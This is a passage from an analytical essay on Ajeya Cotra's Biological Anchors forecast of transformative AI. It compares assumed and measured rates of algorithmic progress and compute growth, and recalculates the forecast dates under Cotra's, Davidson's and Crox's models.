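1 / (0.9/10 + 0.1) ≈ 5.3×

and it can never pass 10×, however cheap prediction becomes. A transformative model might well need a skill like this, such as planning over months, and nobody would see the lack of progress in a perplexity score.

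Her argument about direct optimisation has held up better. Developers pay for training data that resembles the benchmarks, and Scher and the reader who disputed his estimate both thought that benchmark tuning inflated it somewhat. Progress on WeirdML, a programming test that developers have probably not optimised for, stayed on its old trend while progress on the other measures of capability sped up. So models also improve on tasks that developers don't target, but the recent acceleration may not extend to those tasks.

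Hernandez and Brown doubted how far their result generalised, because all their tasks had received heavy investment and people agreed that progress on them had been large. They considered the ideas behind the ImageNet gains, such as sparsity and residual connections, relatively task-agnostic, but thought these might bring only small savings on certain reasoning tasks. Reasoning later improved a great deal, and Ho and Berg put the gain at about 10× on science and mathematics questions. But that gain came from reinforcement learning, a new method for reasoning, so it doesn't show that the older ideas carried over.

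### Progress before a capability appears

Hernandez and Brown also gave a reason to raise the measured rate. Their series starts with AlexNet, so it doesn't count AlexNet's own improvement over earlier systems. Reaching 79.1% accuracy by scaling up the methods of 2011 might have taken an enormous amount of compute. They left this improvement out because it was hard to quantify.

One example is Go. In 2013 DeepMind introduced DQN (deep Q-network), a system that learned to play Atari video games. Three years later its AlphaGo was playing Go at the level of the best professionals. Hernandez and Brown thought that simply scaling up DQN to match AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. A thousandfold reduction in three years is a halving time of under four months. Any ordinary measurement of progress in Go would start from the first AlphaGo system and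 miss that whole reduction.

This matters a great deal for Cotra's forecast, because it covers only the period before a capability appears. The forecast ends when somebody trains the first transformative model, and nobody could start measuring progress in the usual way before then.

Hernandez and Brown suggested that new capabilities might represent an efficiency gain of 100× or more. Multiplying 100× by the 25× they measured between 2012 and 2018 gives 2,500×, which would shorten the halving time from about 15 months to about 6. The 100× and the 1,000× are both guesses, based on capabilities that researchers achieved, such as AlphaGo's. Nobody has listed the capabilities that researchers hoped for in 2013 and still don't have, and the compute needed for those may have hardly fallen.

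The argument can also be taken too far, so that every invention counts as a gain in efficiency. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* points out that a program could in principle play Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, given far more compute than exists in the world. AlphaGo's efficiency gain over that search would be astronomical. Hernandez and Brown accept that such a number might not mean much, and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute instead.

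Yudkowsky raised the same problem as an objection to Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten, he argued that if algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, the old methods with 50 times the compute should match anything deep learning did in 2021. They plainly could not. A halving time of two to three years gives a 50-fold gain in 11 to 17 years, so the objection does count against using Cotra's rates for a period that contains a change of method. She didn't claim that a halving time covers such changes, and she treated breakthroughs separately. The gains that Hernandez and Brown describe lie somewhere between steady progress and a breakthrough, and her model has no obvious place for them.

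### Do harder tasks show faster progress?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes Cotra's error to the choice of benchmark. He says later research showed that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Pushing the frontier is harder than matching AlexNet, so frontier progress has been faster.

The closest match for that research is Erdil and Besiroglu's study of ImageNet. It concluded that the choice of accuracy target could change the halving time about tenfold, although nearly all of that range came from the hardest target. Scher's estimates for recent language models don't rise steadily with difficulty either. The compute needed fell 17× a year for both a score of 30 and a score of 40.

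The scaling experiments provide better support. Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute budgets of 2017 and estimate that the Transformer needs about 77× less compute than an LSTM there, against 7.9× less at 10¹⁵ FLOP. For everything invented between 2012 and 2023, they estimate a gain of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, against 3,360× at 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Over eleven years, these gains imply halving times of about 31 and 11 months.

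So Alexander is probably right about the direction, because a harder target takes more compute and the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. This doesn't mean frontier progress will stay fast. Frontier models were already Transformers in 2020, and the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped by about the same factor at every scale.

### What remains after 2020

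GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so a forecast that starts in 2020 can't include the 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues credit to replacing LSTMs. It can include the 3.7× gain from the Chinchilla rule, which dates from 2022. Multiplied by the 2.6× from everything else, that gives about 9.6×, or a halving time of 11 months if all of the gain came between 2020 and 2023.

This is no slower than the rate for the whole period, because leaving out the Transformer removes eight of the eleven years as well as most of the gain. But 9.6× is generous. Most of the 2.6× is an estimate for mixture-of-experts models, and Cotra's July 2020 draft already mentions one, Google's GShard. Researchers had also published several of the smaller components by then, including RMSNorm and SwiGLU. The Chinchilla rule alone gives 3.7× and a halving time of 19 months, and the final version of Ho and colleagues' paper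 estimates that gain at only 1.6× at PaLM's scale.

Other estimates also start from Transformers of about that time, so the table sets them side by side.

| Progress since a Transformer of 2019 or 2020 | Compute saved | Years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule, Ho and colleagues' value | 1.6× | 3 | 53 months |
| Chinchilla rule, Gundlach and colleagues' value | 3.7× | 3 | 19 months |
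| Chinchilla rule and all other components | 9.6× | 3 | 11 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 15× | 6 | 18 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun, same data | 30× | 7 | 17 months |
| NanoGPT speedrun, better data | 300× | 7 | 10 months |

The halving times run from 10 to 19 months, excluding the first row, which counts only one small correction. They are longer than the measured eight months but shorter than any Cotra assumed, since her shortest was two years. These estimates are rough because three years is a short period and the last three rows come from small models, which would gain little from the Chinchilla rule.

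All six rows also leave out reasoning training. Multiplying Patel and Han's 15× by Ho and Berg's 10× would give a halving time of about 10 months over the six years, if the two gains don't overlap and the 10× applies beyond the benchmarks it came from. I put most weight on a halving time of roughly 10 to 18 months for progress since 2020.

### Why compute growth and algorithmic progress don't simply multiply

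The usual calculation of effective compute multiplies a growing compute budget by an efficiency gain that grows at its own fixed rate. Hernandez and Brown, for example, get 7.5 million× by multiplying a 300,000× increase in compute by a 25× efficiency gain. But the 25× comes from small models trained only to AlexNet's accuracy, and the 300,000× comes from much larger runs. The product is correct only if the efficiency gain was also 25× at the larger scale.

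When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, part of its apparent progress comes from growth in compute. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, equivalent to a halving time of 17 months, but that rate depends on compute budgets growing roughly fourfold a year. Cotra assumed that every two and a half years the price of computation halves and spending doubles, so compute grows only about 1.7-fold a year. Since the advantage grows with roughly the cube root of compute, it would then rise by about 20% a year, a halving time of nearly four years.

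Over a decade, the 63% rate gives a gain of about 130× and the 20% rate about 6×. A forecaster who measures the rate while budgets are growing quickly, then multiplies it by a slower trend in compute, gets about 20 times more effective compute than the scaling curves support. If budgets stopped growing, the extra gain would stop too.

Scale dependence can also make the usual calculation too pessimistic. A method discovered after 2020 might save little compute at today's scale but a great deal at 10³⁰ FLOP. The formula Gundlach and colleagues derive for the Chinchilla rule is an extreme case, because the saving grows roughly with the square root of compute above about 10²³ FLOP. It gives a saving of 3.7× for a typical 2023 model, about 1,000× at the 10²⁸ FLOP of the lifetime anchor, and about 2,000,000× at the 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP of the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's limit on improvement for the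 medium-horizon anchor is 1,000×.

The two million figure shouldn't be added to the forecast, because it applies only if developers would have followed the Kaplan rule all the way up to that scale, and Cotra didn't assume this. Under the Kaplan rule, training data grows with about the 0.37 power of the number of parameters. She used an exponent of about 0.8, which is much closer to the proportional growth of the Chinchilla rule. Her 2020 requirement may already include most of the correction. If so, the Chinchilla rule shouldn't count as progress after 2020 in her model, although it was real progress for the laboratories.

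Cotra accounts for scale crudely in her limits on algorithmic improvement, which rise from 100× for the anchor at 10²⁸ FLOP to 100,000× for the one at 10⁴¹. The maximum gain therefore grows as about the 0.23 power of the compute requirement. Her halving times are also shorter for the larger anchors. But within each anchor, the rate of improvement stays the same however fast or slowly compute grows.

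The rate of discovery may also depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale may show little gain in a small experiment, or even do worse than the old method, so researchers without large budgets may discard it. A shortage of compute would then slow both the use of such methods and the search for them, and a forecast that treats compute and algorithmic progress as independent would miss this. Avoiding the problem would require scaling curves for 2020 methods at the sizes in Cotra's report, where even the smallest anchor needs about 30,000 times as much compute as GPT-3.

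## How much does the forecast change when measured rates replace the assumed ones?

Three later calculations moved Cotra's date earlier, but none of them changed only the algorithmic rate. Cotra revised her forecast in 2022 without changing that rate, Tom Davidson rebuilt the model in 2023, and John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's model in 2025. Separating the effect of the halving time from the effects of the other changes takes some arithmetic.

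### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2020 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. Two years later she put the chances at 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

The main reason was that she now required less of the model. Her draft had pictured one that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning research, because faster AI research would soon produce the remaining abilities. A smaller model trained on shorter tasks might be able to automate that work. She therefore gave more weight to the low end of her range of compute estimates, including an amount close to that needed to scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain.

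She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Her long-run trends combine to increase effective compute about 2.3× a year, so this correction alone moves the forecast two to three years earlier.

Cotra's list of changes doesn't include a new halving time. She wrote that she had extrapolated algorithmic progress as a simple trend without much thought, and that modeling how research spending drives it would be better. A reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, when newer data pointed to one year.

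The Chinchilla rule, which the measurement studies count as progress, pushed Cotra's forecast later. She takes the size of the model from the brain and then works out how much data a model of that size needs. The rule calls for more data than she had assumed, so training takes more compute. A reader objected that developers could still use the old rule, so a better one could only make AI arrive sooner. They disagree because the rule raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized model but lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss. The measured halving times are for fixed performance, so putting them into Cotra's model counts the rule as a reduction in compute, where she counted it as an increase.

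### Davidson's model and Crox's recalculation

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) starts from the same trends as Cotra's model, but in Davidson's model algorithmic and hardware progress depend on how much people invest in research, and AI systems gradually take over some of that research. The model forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumed that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, in line with Cotra's estimates.

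In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says feedback from AI doing research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The online version of Davidson's model gave about 2040 for AI that could automate the whole economy. The algorithmic rate hardly contributed to the earlier forecast, because Davidson's starting rate of about 1.3× a year was slightly slower than Cotra's average.

Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) replaced Davidson's starting rates with Epoch AI's. Davidson assumed that effective compute grew about 2.5× a year. Epoch AI had found that the FLOP used in training grew 4× to 5× a year and that algorithms became about 3× more efficient each year, which together make effective compute grow about 12× a year.

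Nobody can type an algorithmic rate directly into Davidson's model, because the model calculates it from research effort. Each doubling of effort gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that relationship and raised the growth in effort to 2.4× a year, since

2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

Crox also raised the yearly growth in the share of the world's chips used for training AI from about 1.5× to 2.5×, and sped up investment in hardware research. All these changes together moved the forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

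Crox then lowered the compute requirement, arguing that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson thought that going from 1% to 100% would take about a million times more effective compute. Applying that estimate to late-2024 systems, which Crox put at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
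|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The headline date of about 2030 is an average over scenarios whose dates range from 2026 to 2035. Some scenarios assume slower trends, because Crox expected the cost of data centres to approach a trillion dollars per company around 2030.

When Crox recalculates Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers alone, it gives late 2034. Alexander oversimplifies when he writes that those numbers give 2030. They move the forecast five or six years earlier if the requirement stays the same, but only three or four years earlier once it has fallen. Both ranges include the effect of faster growth in compute, so faster algorithmic progress by itself moves the forecast less.

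The lower requirement is also the less well supported of the two changes. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data. The evidence includes a METR test in which two late-2024 models scored about as well on research engineering tasks as human experts given roughly four hours. Using this evidence to estimate a share of all AI research, and then the compute needed for the remaining 97.5%, takes a lot of guesswork. Crox notes that a starting share of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially.

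### How much of the gap comes from algorithms

Alexander compares what Cotra and Davidson expected with what Epoch AI measured. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×. They expected algorithmic progress of 1.3× a year, but it was 3×. He thinks they were close on spending and the price of computation but didn't account for companies training models for longer.

The annual growth factor of effective compute was about 3 times the expected one, and algorithms contributed a factor of 2.3 of that. Because growth factors multiply, the fair way to divide the gap is on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for 77% of the error and compute for 23%.

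However, the expected 3.6× is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Crox gives 2.5× for Davidson's model, and Cotra's long-run trends come to about 2.3×. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of actual compute is also 3.6×, so Alexander may have mixed up two entries in a table. With either of the lower figures, algorithms account for only about 53% of the error, and faster growth in compute accounts for the rest.

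Alexander puts the gap that AI had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, that means reaching 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which is between the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor and Davidson's requirement. This takes about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6× a year and about 12 years at 10.7×. The next table repeats the calculation with Cotra's long-run trends, then changes one trend at a time.

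| Growth in compute | Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74× (Cotra) | 1.34× (Cotra) | 2.3× | 33 | 2053 |
| 1.74× (Cotra) | 3× (measured) | 5.2× | 17 | 2037 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 1.34× (Cotra) | 4.8× | 18 | 2038 |
| 3.6× (measured) | 3× (measured) | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

The top row comes within a year of Cotra's actual median of 2052. That is partly luck, since her model also uses a probability distribution and caps every trend, but it suggests that 2.3× summarizes her assumptions better than 3.6×. In this calculation, the measured algorithmic rate brings the date forward by 16 years. Measured growth in compute would have brought it forward almost as much by itself.

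### What the improvement limits do

The table leaves out Cotra's improvement limits, which run from 100× to 100,000×. With an eight-month halving time, algorithms would reach a 100-fold limit in about 4.4 years and a 1,000-fold limit in about 6.6. Counting from 2020, progress would have ended in 2024 on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and in 2026 on the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms would reach even the evolution anchor's 100,000-fold limit in 11 years.

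Take the medium-horizon anchor, whose median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If compute grows at Cotra's 1.74× a year, the dates are:

| Improvement limit | 24-month halving time | 8-month halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000× (Cotra's) | 2053 | 2053 |
| 100,000× | 2048 | 2045 |
| None | 2048 | 2036 |

With Cotra's own limit on algorithmic progress, tripling its speed doesn't change the date. Algorithms supply three of the eleven orders of magnitude at either rate, and they reach that limit well before 2053, when compute finishes supplying the other eight. A faster rate would bring the date forward in cases where the true requirement is much lower than the median, because the model could then become affordable before algorithms reached their limit. This raises the chance of an early date without moving the middle of the distribution much.

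Putting the measured rate into Cotra's spreadsheet barely changes the forecast if the limits on total algorithmic progress stay the same. For the measured rate to have its full effect on this anchor, the limit would have to rise from a factor of a thousand to about 15 million.

A 15-million-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency would bring the requirement down to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than Cotra's 2020 median for the lifetime anchor. Anyone who accepts the 2036 date therefore has to think that machine learning will become as efficient as a growing child within about 16 years. Benchmarks kept improving through 2026, which is weak evidence that the limits on algorithmic gains were too low for the anchors that need less compute. The evidence is weak because the limits apply to a model that nobody has trained.

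Alexander's calculation doesn't limit how much algorithms can improve. At 3× a year for 12 years, they would become more than 350,000 times more efficient, which exceeds the highest limit Cotra set for any anchor.

### From 1.6× to 10× a year

The measured rate is very uncertain. Experiments that start from a 2019 Transformer found about 1.6× a year, and Anson Ho's best guess for current progress is 10×. These rates give the following dates for the same twelve orders of magnitude, without limits.

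| Algorithmic progress | Date if compute grows 1.74× a year | Date if compute grows 3.6× a year | Training compute in the 3.6× case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× a year | 2047 | 2036 | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| 3× a year | 2037 | 2032 | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 10× a year | 2030 | 2028 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If compute keeps growing 3.6× a year, uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve moves the forecast date by only 8 years. With the slower compute growth that Cotra assumes, it moves the date by 17 years, because algorithms then account for more of the progress.

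The last column shows why the 2036 date is too early. Crox expected energy to become a constraint on training runs at about 10²⁹ FLOP, chips and data at about 10³⁰, and communication within data centres at about 10³¹. A run of 2 × 10³² FLOP would exceed all of these limits. If algorithms improve only 1.6× a year, compute will probably stop growing at 3.6× a year long before it reaches that size, and the date will move towards the 2040s. If algorithms improved 10× a year, developers wouldn't come near these constraints.

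The 2028 date is also questionable because Ho's guess is about recent progress, but the table applies it from 2020. If algorithms improved 3× a year until 2023 and 10× a year after that, the date would be about a year later.

Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the compute requirement. Each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by almost three years at 2.3× a year, but by less than one year at 10.7×. The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so the gap between their dates narrows from 35 years to less than 13. This is the main way the measured rates could make the forecast more precise, but it depends on both trends continuing for that long.

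### Does one wrong number explain the error?

The original forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander now thinks the middle of that range is about twenty years too late. He is comparing one forecast with another, since nobody has yet trained a transformative model.

Alexander blames one mistaken input in a basically sound method. He thinks the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He says correcting the algorithmic rate alone would have brought Cotra very close.

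The arithmetic only partly supports him. Using the measured rate moves the date from 2053 to about 2037, but only if the limits on improvement are also removed, and his review doesn't discuss those limits. Her forecast also underestimated how fast compute would grow, so at least three of its inputs were wrong, and all of them made the date later.

One reader of Alexander's review suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's forecast date beforehand, and that if the algorithmic rate had been higher, some other number would have changed to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one relevant study to work from in 2020, and that even rounding its result in the other direction would have left the date much too late.

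Using Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time without adjustment moves the forecast from 2053 to about 2046, and using the 13 months from integer programming moves it to about 2043. Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timeline without raising the algorithmic rate, so she had room to change the forecast through other inputs. She wrote in that update that she felt pressure in both directions, because large changes would make her earlier work look unreasonable while most of her social circle already believed in short timelines. The numbers don't show how much these pressures affected her forecast.

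### Would a distribution have helped?

Alexander thinks Cotra could plausibly have caught the mistake if she had used distributions for her rates, as Marius Hobbhahn wanted, instead of single values. A formal sensitivity analysis might then have shown how much her forecast depended on algorithms. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered, but her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

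A distribution of halving times would have helped only if it had been wide enough to include a 3× annual gain, which is a halving time of under eight months. The obvious choice in 2020 was Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months, which gives dates from 2043 to 2055 for a requirement twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. The only evidence then for rates as fast as 3× a year was Hernandez and Brown's short comparisons for translation and games. The limits on improvement would also have needed distributions, or the faster rates would have made little difference.

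Still, Hobbhahn's approach would have made the forecast more honest about early dates. It would also have shown which number deserved more research.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that neither he nor Cotra knew when AI would arrive and that her premises were clearly false. If pressed on the direction of the error, he would say her dates were too late. He had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argues that bad timelines, with Cotra's as his main example, controlled funding and crowded out better views. He published the claim to invite rebuttals.

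*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) gives a more detailed version of the objection. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. But the method fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, and averaging several anchors doesn't fix that. The post's main example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. The post argues that any process that produces such a number and keeps it should make people doubt the other anchors too, even though the high and low anchors cancel out.

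This is a fair criticism of the anchors, but it doesn't explain the size of the error. Cotra's date was late mainly because her growth rates, which she based on measured trends, were slow. If the anchors had been badly wrong, correcting those rates would have given a date that looked absurd. Instead it gives the 2030s, which many forecasters find reasonable, though Alexander acknowledges that this agreement could be luck.

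The post also disputes his claim that no new paradigm has appeared. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer. It estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. The post describes this shift as the kind of change that Yudkowsky expected and Cotra's model couldn't represent. One commenter replied that reasoning models were a large one-time gain, because long answers soon cost more than hiring people.

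Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Ho and Berg estimate a tenfold gain, which supports him because it is one order of magnitude, or about a year of progress at 10.7× growth per year. But their estimate covers early reasoning models on two benchmarks, and later gains may be larger.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, set each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and remembers getting a median of about 2030. A critic objected that a method that can give either 2030 or 2050 only disguises the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he accepted that they still played a central part.

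Cotra's estimate kept changing. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or until about 2036, for AI to be able to automate 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years. Ege Erdil, who had helped to measure the nine-month halving time for image classifiers, gave the longest, 40 years. Cotra later wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, because they had more experience with the newest systems.
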